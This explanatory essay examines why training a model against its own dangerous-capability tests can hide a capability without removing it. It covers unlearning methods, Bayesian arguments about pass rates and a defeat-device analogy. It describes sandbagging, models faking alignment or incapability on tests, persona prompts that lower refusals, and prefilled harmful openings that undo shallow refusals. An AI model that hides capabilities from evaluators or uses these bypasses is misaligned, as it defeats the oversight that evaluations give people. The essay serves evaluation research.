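# Why training a model against its own dangerous-capability tests can leave the capability in place

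## What dangerous-capability tests measure and how a model can be trained against them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The results help companies decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. If a model scores high, the company can restrict access, add filters, or train the model further until the score falls. After such training, a low score could mean that the model has lost the capability, or that it still has the capability but no longer displays it under the test conditions.

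A model passes a dangerous-capability test by scoring low enough to stay under a capability threshold, which the company sets in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes these thresholds as the capabilities at which a developer needs additional safety measures. A pass therefore means that the model failed to do certain things on a fixed collection of tests, called the evaluation suite.

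### A question and a task

Many suites contain multiple-choice questions. One widely used public set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its four-option questions cover biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. There are 3,668 of them by the count in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), a paper on making models lose knowledge. Experts wrote the questions about precursors and components of dangerous knowledge and left out the most sensitive material, so that publishing the set would not itself help an attacker.

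A harmless question of the same form would be: "Which part of a cell produces most of its energy? A. The nucleus. B. The mitochondrion. C. The ribosome. D. The cell membrane." The prompt ends with "Answer:", and a program checks how much probability the model gives each of the four letters as the next piece of text, then counts the most likely letter as its answer. Random guessing would score about 25%. On the biosecurity questions in Li and colleagues' tests, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% and GPT-4 scored 81.6%.

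An attacker needs more than facts, and Li and colleagues concede that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine its facts into the steps of building a weapon. Agentic tests come closer to measuring whether a model can carry out an attack, because the model works through a task with tools. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 such tasks from hacking competitions. In one of them, the model gets the address of a small login site and its source code. One file gives away a username and password, and another contains a programming mistake that lets a visitor skip the one-time codes. The model has to find both flaws and combine them to reach a hidden string, the "flag". It writes a command, a Linux machine set up for the test runs it and returns the output, and this repeats for up to 15 rounds. The model scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it does not.

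The best of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tried solved 17.5% of the tasks. Evaluators have since had to build much harder ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

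### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguish capability, which is what a model can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do, including whether it would put a capability to harmful use. A single test can easily mix up the two. They recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it misbehaved, so capability should be tested without assuming good intentions. Even a well-behaved model can be dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user.

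In practice, models with similar dangerous knowledge can differ in how often they comply with harmful requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models that were current in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the WMDP chemistry questions correctly. The testers then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might plausibly make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the compliance figures might have concluded that o1 knew less chemistry.

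Some scoring rules don't distinguish a refusal from ignorance. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts a refusal or an unreadable reply as a wrong answer. This is reasonable for a medical exam, because a candidate who declines to answer has not shown the knowledge. But under the same rule in a dangerous-capability test, a model that knows the answer and declines to give it gets the same zero as a model that doesn't know it. The hacking tasks also count refusals as failures, because a model that refuses never produces the flag. Zhang and colleagues encountered refusals while testing prompts, so they told the model that it was a cybersecurity expert assessing a system's vulnerabilities. After that, only two of the eight models still refused on ethical grounds.

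WMDP's letter-based scoring largely avoids this problem, because one of the four letters always has the highest probability. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the WMDP questions, once with the answer options and several times without them. The models refused a substantial share of the questions without options but almost none with them. When given options, they picked the right letter about as often on questions they had mostly refused as on those they had never refused. So for an ordinary chat model, a multiple-choice score is a fair measure of the knowledge that refusal training has left in place. This doesn't hold if training has targeted the choice of letter itself. A model that has learned to pick wrong letters for facts it knows is hard to distinguish from one that is guessing,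 unless it does so often enough to score far below the 25% expected from chance. Such a low score would be a sign that the model can still find the right answer and is avoiding it.

A model can also fail a test for more mundane reasons. Mythos Preview could not complete the AI Security Institute's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems. The institute cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office-IT part of the network. A month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's follow-up, quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

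### Narrow suppression, broad suppression and removal

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to inputs. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a finished model through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs together with the outputs it wants, and training makes those outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

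Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy, and fine-tunes it until it gets the question above wrong. The fine-tuning could have produced the wrong answer in three different ways.

Under narrow suppression, the model fails the test question it was trained to fail and perhaps close copies of it, but it still correctly explains why muscle cells contain so many mitochondria when a user asks.

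Under broad suppression, the model also fails the muscle question and any other question a user might ordinarily ask about how cells get their energy. But the weights still hold the fact, and something stronger than a prompt can bring it back. Researchers can check this with a retraining test, in which they train a copy of the model on other facts from cell biology and see whether the omitted fact returns.

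Removal means the weights no longer hold the information the model would need to answer a question. Restoring that information would require teaching it to the model again.

| State of the model | The suite's own question | Other questions that need the fact | After retraining on other cell biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | right | right | right |
| Narrow suppression | wrong | right | right |
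| Broad suppression | wrong | wrong | right again |
| Removal | wrong | wrong | still wrong |

A developer who has only the suite's scores can't tell the last three rows apart, because they are identical in the first column of results. Real cases are also less clear-cut than the table, since a suite holds hundreds of questions and the same round of training may remove the knowledge behind some of them while only suppressing it for the rest.

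Researchers use similar terms for "unlearning", training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep everything else. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) uses "removal" only for methods that aim to eliminate the influence of particular training data on a model's weights, and "suppression" for methods that target its outputs. *Position* (2026) defends a stricter definition, which compares the model with one that never trained on the material. Suppression is often more practical. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, true removal often requires changing all of a model's weights, which is hard at scale and may damage its other abilities.

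### Three ways to train against a suite

The crudest way to train a model against a dangerous-capability test is to fine-tune it on the test's own questions. A developer could pair every question with a wrong letter or with "I don't know", or use reinforcement learning to reward low scores. Shevlane and colleagues warn that evaluations stop indicating risk once researchers train models directly to pass them. They compare doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleaner when their software detected a test. They also worry that test questions posted online could end up in a model's training data by accident. For a dangerous-capability test, this would more likely raise the score than lower it, since the model would be learning the correct answers.

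A developer can also leave the items alone and train on material from the same domain. Li and colleagues did this with a method they call Cut. They did not train on WMDP questions. For biology they used research papers, including the papers from which the question writers had worked, so the training data sat very close to the test. Cut acts on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads a text. For a topic such as penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weak points), they recorded the original model's activations on a prompt telling it that it is a novice at the topic, and subtracted its activations on a prompt telling it that it is an expert. The difference, $h$, points from expert towards novice. Training then minimises

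$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x) - (M_{\text{frozen}}(x) + c\,h)\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is a hazardous text, $M_{\text{frozen}}$ and $M_{\text{updated}}$ are the activations of the original model and of the model in training, and $c$ sets the size of the push. A second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, penalises any change in the activations on Wikipedia text, and the full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where a larger $\alpha$ protects more of the model's general ability.

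Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while its average on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Accuracy also fell on 122 biosecurity questions that Li and colleagues had kept private, so the model had not just learned to fail the published questions. On MMLU's virology questions, accuracy dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%, which they count as damage because they had wanted the model to keep introductory virology. These drops don't show that the knowledge was removed. When Li and colleagues gave a related model the same training and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, its cybersecurity score recovered, so the knowledge either had stayed in the weights or was easy to teach again.

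The remaining way is to select a model by its test scores, without training on the items or anything like them. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, and usually train several variants with different settings. A developer might run the suite on twenty of these candidates and release the one that scores lowest while still being useful. Repeatedly adjusting the training and stopping once the score falls below the threshold is also selection by test score.

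Unlearning researchers ordinarily select models by their test scores, with no intent to cheat. For one of the methods they compared with their own, Li and colleagues tried 36 combinations of four learning rates, three training lengths and three weightings, and they plotted the results of their searches by WMDP and MMLU accuracy. Choosing the best point on such a plot means selecting a model by its test score. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* likewise tuned one setting of its method on a different benchmark, made of fictitious material, and kept the best-performing value. Shevlane and colleagues think that even a general policy of not training models that fail evaluations exerts some selection pressure, though less than direct training does.

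### Training that brings a capability out

Evaluators can also fine-tune on test-like tasks for the opposite purpose, to reveal what a model can do. An evaluator who suspects that a model can do more than it has shown fine-tunes a separate copy on tasks resembling those in the suite, with correct solutions. The evaluator then runs the suite on the copy, records the score, and discards the copy. The model released to users never receives those weight changes.

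This fine-tuning is a form of elicitation, the search for the best performance a model can reach. Shevlane and colleagues include elicitation among the qualities of a good set of evaluations, because ordinary prompting can miss much of what a model can do. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. A model might also sandbag, meaning that it performs below its ability on the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most evaluations of AI risk as biased towards underestimating the worst case, and elicitation by fine-tuning is one way to reduce that bias.

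Fine-tuning may, however, teach the copy something the original could not do. Evaluators can limit this risk by training only a little and keeping the test items out of the training set. Even then, a high score leaves some doubt about whether the original had the capability. A low score after a serious attempt to elicit the capability is much stronger evidence of its absence than a low score without such an attempt.

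The two practices may be hard to tell apart from the data alone, since both involve fine-tuning on the same sort of task. They differ in which answers the training rewards and which copy goes to users. A developer that discards the copy but uses its score to decide which checkpoint of the main model to release has still let the suite shape the released model.

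## The theoretical argument: why a pass loses value once the test has shaped the training

Suppose cell biology were dangerous enough that a developer wanted to remove a model's knowledge of it. The model gets 80% on an exam of 500 multiple-choice questions about the subject, and the developer trains it until its score falls to 25%. The new score can't show whether the knowledge is gone, but the way training works gives reasons to doubt that it is.

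### Many different models earn the same low score

The 500 questions are a sample of the many thousands that someone could ask about cells. Before the training has targeted those questions, a model that fails them probably fails most of the others too, just as a student who fails a surprise exam probably doesn't know the subject. Even then the inference has limits. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a score on a standard set of questions predicts performance on further questions from that set, but real-world tasks don't come from the set.

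Once a model has been trained against the suite, evaluators can no longer assume that nothing has singled out the test questions. An enormous number of settings of the model's weights produce wrong answers to the 500 questions. At some of these settings the model knows no cell biology, while at others it knows as much as before but picks a wrong letter on any exam question about cells. Training for low scores rewards all these settings equally and stops at whichever it reaches first.

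*Position* describes how unlearning benchmarks that count failed answers as forgetting give a built-in advantage to methods that block answers, because those methods optimise exactly what the benchmarks count. In the paper's example, a model has learned from someone's mathematical reasoning without permission and must now unlearn it. A developer could train the model to fail every problem in the unauthorised data. But if the data also made the model better at mathematics in general, the model might still solve other hard problems just as well as before, and a test built from the original problems would miss this.

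### Why blocking an answer usually takes a smaller change

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest from the current weights. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning as implicitly finding solutions close to the pretrained model. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), which studies networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, builds on earlier findings that the initial weights influence which solution training reaches.

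If a model knows cell biology, blocking its right answers on a test takes a smaller change than erasing the knowledge. The model can already recognise an exam question about cells, so the training only has to connect that recognition to a wrong multiple-choice answer. To erase the knowledge, the training would have to change whatever the model uses to work out the right answer, and much of that serves other purposes. For example, what a model knows about mitochondria also helps it explain why muscles tire and why some inherited diseases cause weakness.

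Whole capabilities are harder to isolate than single facts. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), a specific fact is typically localised, while a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, and so involves more of the model's parameters. A harmful capability could arise from a combination of harmless facts, leaving no dangerous fact to erase.

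*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how updates aimed at hazardous tasks also damage benign ones, because the two share vocabulary and reasoning pathways. Developers usually add a penalty for that damage to the training loss, as Li and colleagues did with their term for Wikipedia text. Erasing shared knowledge then lowers the part of the loss that targets hazardous tasks but raises the penalty, whereas a well-placed block lowers the hazardous part and leaves the penalty almost unchanged.

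In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found this pattern in artificial tasks that let them examine what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities and typically added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a "wrapper". Further training on a task that needed the wrapped capability revived it within a few steps. These artificial tasks are very different from virology, though, and no one has proved that the nearest low-scoring model has suppressed the capability rather than lost it. Training for longer or in larger steps may also move the weights well past the nearest point where the capability is blocked.

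### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far the value of a pass can drop. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 models go through a treatment meant to remove a capability, and the developer does not use the test suite at any point in the treatment. The treatment works on 200 of them, so the prior chance of removal is 0.20. A model without the capability passes the suite with probability 0.98, since a few will fail through lucky guesses. A model that still has the capability passes with probability 0.05.

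On these numbers, 196 of the 200 models without the capability pass, and so do 40 of the 800 that still have it. A pass therefore raises the probability that the capability has been removed from 0.20 to 0.83 (196 of 236).

Now suppose that the developer trains against the suite, and that this removes the capability no more often than before but teaches the capable models to fail the suite's questions. A capable model now passes with probability 0.95. Then 760 capable models pass, along with the same 196 without the capability. The chance that a model that passes has lost the capability is only 0.21, so the developer learns almost nothing from the test.

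The same calculation in terms of odds separates the strength of the evidence from the starting point:

$$\frac{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{capable}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{removed})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{capable})}\times\frac{P(\text{removed})}{P(\text{capable})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It was 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, before the suite shaped the training, and 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, afterwards. At a ratio of exactly 1, a pass would provide no information. A pass rate therefore means little without the test's sensitivity. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, compares a 97% pass rate on a test with 60% sensitivity to the same rate on a test with 99% sensitivity. In this example, sensitivity is the share of capable models that the suite catches, and training against the suite has cut it from 95% to 5%.

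Even without such training, 0.05 may be too low an estimate of how often a capable model passes the suite. Barnett and Thiergart note that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. The Bayesian version is less absolute, because a pass is still some evidence if capable models usually don't pass. If weak elicitation meant that 30% of capable models passed, the posterior probability that the model in the example lacks the capability would fall from 0.83 to 0.45.

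### Discarding failures instead of training on them

The developer could also use the suite only to accept or reject finished models, discarding each candidate that fails and making the next one independently. However many candidates it discards, the suite never influences a candidate's training, so a capable candidate still passes with probability 0.05 and the likelihood ratio is still 19.6.

The result still depends on how often the developer's method removes the capability. Suppose that only 2% of candidates lack it. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 20 without the capability and 49 with it would pass, so a model that passes has a 0.29 chance of lacking the capability. The developer would need to test about 15 candidates on average to get one pass.

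*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay posted on the Alignment Forum in March 2025, makes this argument about tests of alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developers intended. In the essay's example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model that fails has nearly the same weights as a misaligned model that passes. If developers save the test for the end and start again after each failure, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the training objective instead penalizes failing the test, the essay predicts that the chance will stay near 10%, because training will turn detectably misaligned models into undetectably misaligned ones.

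The author illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about how training behaves, as the author acknowledges. The author also concedes that developers rarely draw candidates at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually aim for the best score they can get. Validation also helps little when the test is poor and few models are aligned. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

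A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test changes both fractions on the right of the odds formula. Training may ruin the likelihood ratio and still be worthwhile if it makes enough of the models aligned in the first place. This could happen if training takes place early, before a model can fake its answers. The reply is right about the arithmetic. In the invented example about capabilities, training against the suite would have to remove the capability from about 83% of models to match the 0.83 probability that a pass gave before, because a pass now adds almost no evidence.

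### How far the argument carries over to capabilities

The essay assumes without argument that a small change to a failing model can produce one that passes but has the same flaw. There are reasons to expect this for capabilities, since blocking a capability usually takes only a small change to a model that has it. The warning against training on the test therefore applies well to dangerous-capability tests.

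The case for validation applies less well to removing capabilities, because it requires independent candidates. A developer who wants to remove a capability typically fine-tunes several variants of one pretrained model, all of which have learned from the same biology texts. If the method only suppresses the capability, it remains in every variant. One commenter on the essay raised this problem for alignment, and someone who replied added that each failure should lower confidence in the developer's ideas.

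This can change the result drastically. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a removal method is equally likely to be good, removing the capability from 40% of variants, or useless, removing it from none. The average is 20%, as before, and if the first variant passes, the chance that it lacks the capability is again 0.83. But if ten variants fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that the eleventh lacks the capability is only about 0.05. The ten failures make it very likely that the method is useless, and a useless method still produces a passing model one time in twenty.

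Testing for capabilities has one advantage over testing for alignment, because testers can train a copy of the model to perform well. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, an essay from 2023, argues that a deceptive model could easily pretend to be aligned but would struggle to hide a capability while being fine-tuned on a task that requires it. A commenter explains that in such fine-tuning, acting aligned gets a low loss and acting incapable gets a high one. Training against a dangerous-capability suite instead gives a low loss for acting incapable, so it is no more likely to correct a hidden capability than hidden misalignment. Testers regain the advantage only by fine-tuning a copy on correct answers. Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires having correct answers, which testers won't have for attacks that no human has thought of.

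### Goodhart's law

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his 1975 formulation that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000), in a web page on the law's origins, credits this more general restatement to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who discussed it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audits of British universities.

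Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and two of them match the two uses of a test suite. When people select by an imperfect measure, they also select for its errors (regressional Goodhart). When people intervene on the measure itself, they can break its link to the goal. The paper's example is a teacher who changes the grades, which doesn't help the pupils learn and makes the grades useless for judging what they have learned. Fine-tuning a model on the suite's own items comes close to changing the grades.

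Picking the lowest-scoring of many candidates produces the selection effect. Suppose twenty variants are equally capable, each averaging 35% on tests of 100 questions, and their scores vary independently. The lowest score will typically be around 26%, close to guessing, though that variant is no less capable than the others. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* avoids this effect by assuming a fixed pass mark. A developer can avoid it by setting the threshold beforehand and accepting the first candidate that meets it, or by testing the chosen candidate on fresh questions.

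The damage from selecting on a measure depends on how large the measure's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure $M$ as the true goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$, so that $M = G + \xi$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If large errors are common enough, with a power-law distribution whose tail is thicker than the goal's, then among the top values of $M$, a higher $M$ goes with a lower $G$. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case in which the measure stays informative throughout and the goal reaches its maximum, so the slogan that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target is too strong.

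For a capability suite, $M$ would be how badly the model does on the test and $G$ how little of the capability it has. Test scores have a floor, so results about extreme values apply only loosely. But a narrowly suppressed model has the kind of large error that makes selection dangerous, because it scores very low while keeping almost all of the capability. If even one of twenty candidates is like this, choosing the candidate with the lowest score will tend to select it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that Bayesian reasoning can correct for ordinary regressional errors, but that it is harder to anticipate what happens when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which anyone checked the measure.

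### The Volkswagen emissions software

Shevlane and colleagues' comparison with Volkswagen also fits in details they don't give. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

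The Justice Department's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, traces the scheme to 2006, when Volkswagen's engineers began designing an engine for stricter US limits. Those involved realised they could not build one that would both meet the limits and attract enough customers, so they decided to cheat the test. The software recognised the standard driving cycles, which were public. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulators' list of the signals it used: steering wheel position, vehicle speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure.

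A developer that wants both a low score and a useful model faces a similar trade-off, and a fixed public test suite resembles a published driving cycle. The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road and published the discrepancy in March 2014. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its vehicles in use, with the same type of portable equipment the researchers had used.

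The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect because its engineers wrote their software deliberately, while training can produce a block that nobody planned. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, therefore defines a "defeat device" in AI without reference to intent. The model's behaviour must depend on a feature that distinguishes tests from real use, nobody must have declared this dependence, and the model must do better on the test's stated criterion as a result. Ferrara distinguishes that criterion, such as a score, from the test's intended purpose of measuring the underlying capability accurately.

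A model that fails exam questions about cells but explains cells to anyone who asks fits this definition if the developer hasn't disclosed the difference. A broadly suppressed model doesn't, because it behaves the same way in the test and in ordinary use. Its closest equivalent is a car that runs clean in the laboratory and on the road until a mechanic modifies the engine.

### When the argument fails

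The argument assumes that suppressing a capability takes less change to the model than removing it, which isn't always true. A test suite might cover exam questions, essays, translations, computer code and long tasks with tools. If the model needed a separate block for each, making all those blocks could take more change than destroying the knowledge that all the tasks depend on.

Testing a broader range of questions may not be enough to make training remove the capability, because one block can suppress a whole domain. Li and colleagues' method, Cut, pushes the activations for all hazardous text on a topic in one fixed direction, whatever form the question takes. A developer could make suppression harder by also scoring copies of the model after retraining, since a block that a little retraining undoes would then no longer produce a low score.

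The argument also weakens when little else depends on the capability. Suppose a model has memorised a password from a single document. Erasing the password would damage nothing else, so a penalty for lost general ability would not count against it. Removal is more likely than in the cell-biology case, but still not certain, because stopping the model from outputting the password would satisfy the training objective just as well. An isolated dangerous fact may be similar to the password, but the ability to find flaws in software is very different, because it draws on most of what makes a model a good programmer.

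Held-out items, which the developer keeps away from training and from every decision made during it, can restore some of the evidence. A model that has only learned to fail particular questions will answer new ones correctly, so private questions in the suite's own format, such as the 122 that Li and colleagues kept back, can expose it. But these questions can miss a model that has learned to fail every multiple-choice question on the topic. Catching that model requires a different format, such as essays, practical problems or conversations.

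Broad suppression holds up even on varied held-out questions. If training against the suite in the invented example leaves 500 of the 800 capable models narrowly suppressed and 300 broadly suppressed, a varied held-out set might be passed by 5% of the narrowly suppressed models, 95% of the broadly suppressed ones, and 98% of those without the capability. A pass then means a 0.39 chance that the capability was removed, which is better than 0.21 but well short of 0.83. Nearly all the other models that pass are broadly suppressed, so adding more questions of any kind would not help much. To tell a broadly suppressed model from one that has lost the capability, a tester has to look inside the model or change its weights.

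## Evidence from inside models: what suppression training changes

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a single number, called the loss. Developers and researchers commonly suppress knowledge with refusal training, gradient difference, or RMU, the successor to Cut. The loss formulas for these three methods include no term for the knowledge that remains in the weights.

### What the training rewards

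A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. For refusal training, a developer collects harmful requests and a refusal for each. The model then trains on the standard fine-tuning loss, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write in this form:

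$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the refusal, $|y|$ its length in tokens and $\theta$ the model's weights. $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the refusal's $t$-th token, given the request and the refusal's earlier tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all request-refusal pairs. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the refusal approaches one, whether or not the model could have written a correct answer instead.

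Gradient difference uses a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of harmless text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ are both ordinary prediction losses, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the harmless text counts. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the hazardous text.

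Suppose the forget set includes the sentence about mitochondria producing a cell's energy, and the model gives the word "mitochondria" a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. If the model had lost the fact and were guessing evenly among four parts of the cell, the probability would be 0.25 and the loss 1.39. Gradient difference keeps pushing the loss higher, without limit. At a probability of 0.0001, the loss is 9.2. To make the right word that much less likely than the wrong ones, the model must either still distinguish it from them or stop producing sensible text on the topic.

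RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, came out of a surprise about Cut. Cut pushed activations from "expert" towards "novice", but when Li and colleagues took the method apart, they found that the direction didn't matter. Cut worked because it made the activations larger. RMU therefore pushes them in a random direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

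$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ weights the retain term. In these formulas, $x_f$ is a hazardous text of $L_f$ tokens and $x_r$ is a Wikipedia text of $L_r$ tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ denotes the activations at token $t$ in one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ denotes the same activations in the original model. The developer draws the unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ at random once and keeps it fixed, and $c$ sets how far along $\mathbf{u}$ to push the activations. The double bars with the exponent give the squared distance between two sets of activations.

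A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Li and colleagues explain that oversized activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process. For Zephyr-7B they chose layer 7 as that early layer and updated weights only in layers 5, 6 and 7. The model's WMDP and MMLU scores fell by about as much as they had under Cut, but the weights after layer 7 were unchanged, so any knowledge stored there remained. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

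RMU does resist some determined prompting. Li and colleagues ran an automatic search for text strings that would make a model answer a hazardous question. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, but the result is what we would expect from broad suppression.

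A model that had never seen the hazardous material would not be the best solution to any of the three objectives. Its refusal loss would be high, because it would have no habit of refusing. Its loss under gradient difference would be middling, because it would be guessing. It would do badly under RMU, because nothing would have moved its activations near $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Training on these objectives might still destroy knowledge as a side effect, and researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether it does.

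### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues studied refusal training in two small model families, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, by comparing each chat model with its base model, the version before safety training. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Those opening words were enough to prevent most harmful answers. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without any training. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that an apology rarely leads into a set of instructions. A developer can therefore make such a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

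To see whether real refusal training takes this shortcut, they fed harmful answers to both models and compared their predictions token by token. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

which is zero when the chat model ($\pi_{\text{aligned}}$) and the base model ($\pi_{\text{base}}$) give the same probabilities to every possible next token, and grows as they diverge. The gap was large at the first few tokens of the answer and much smaller afterwards. So once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first several tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. They call this "shallow safety alignment".

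They attribute this to gaps in what the training covers. People who write example refusals don't write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized. The later parts of a harmful answer therefore receive hardly any training from either method.

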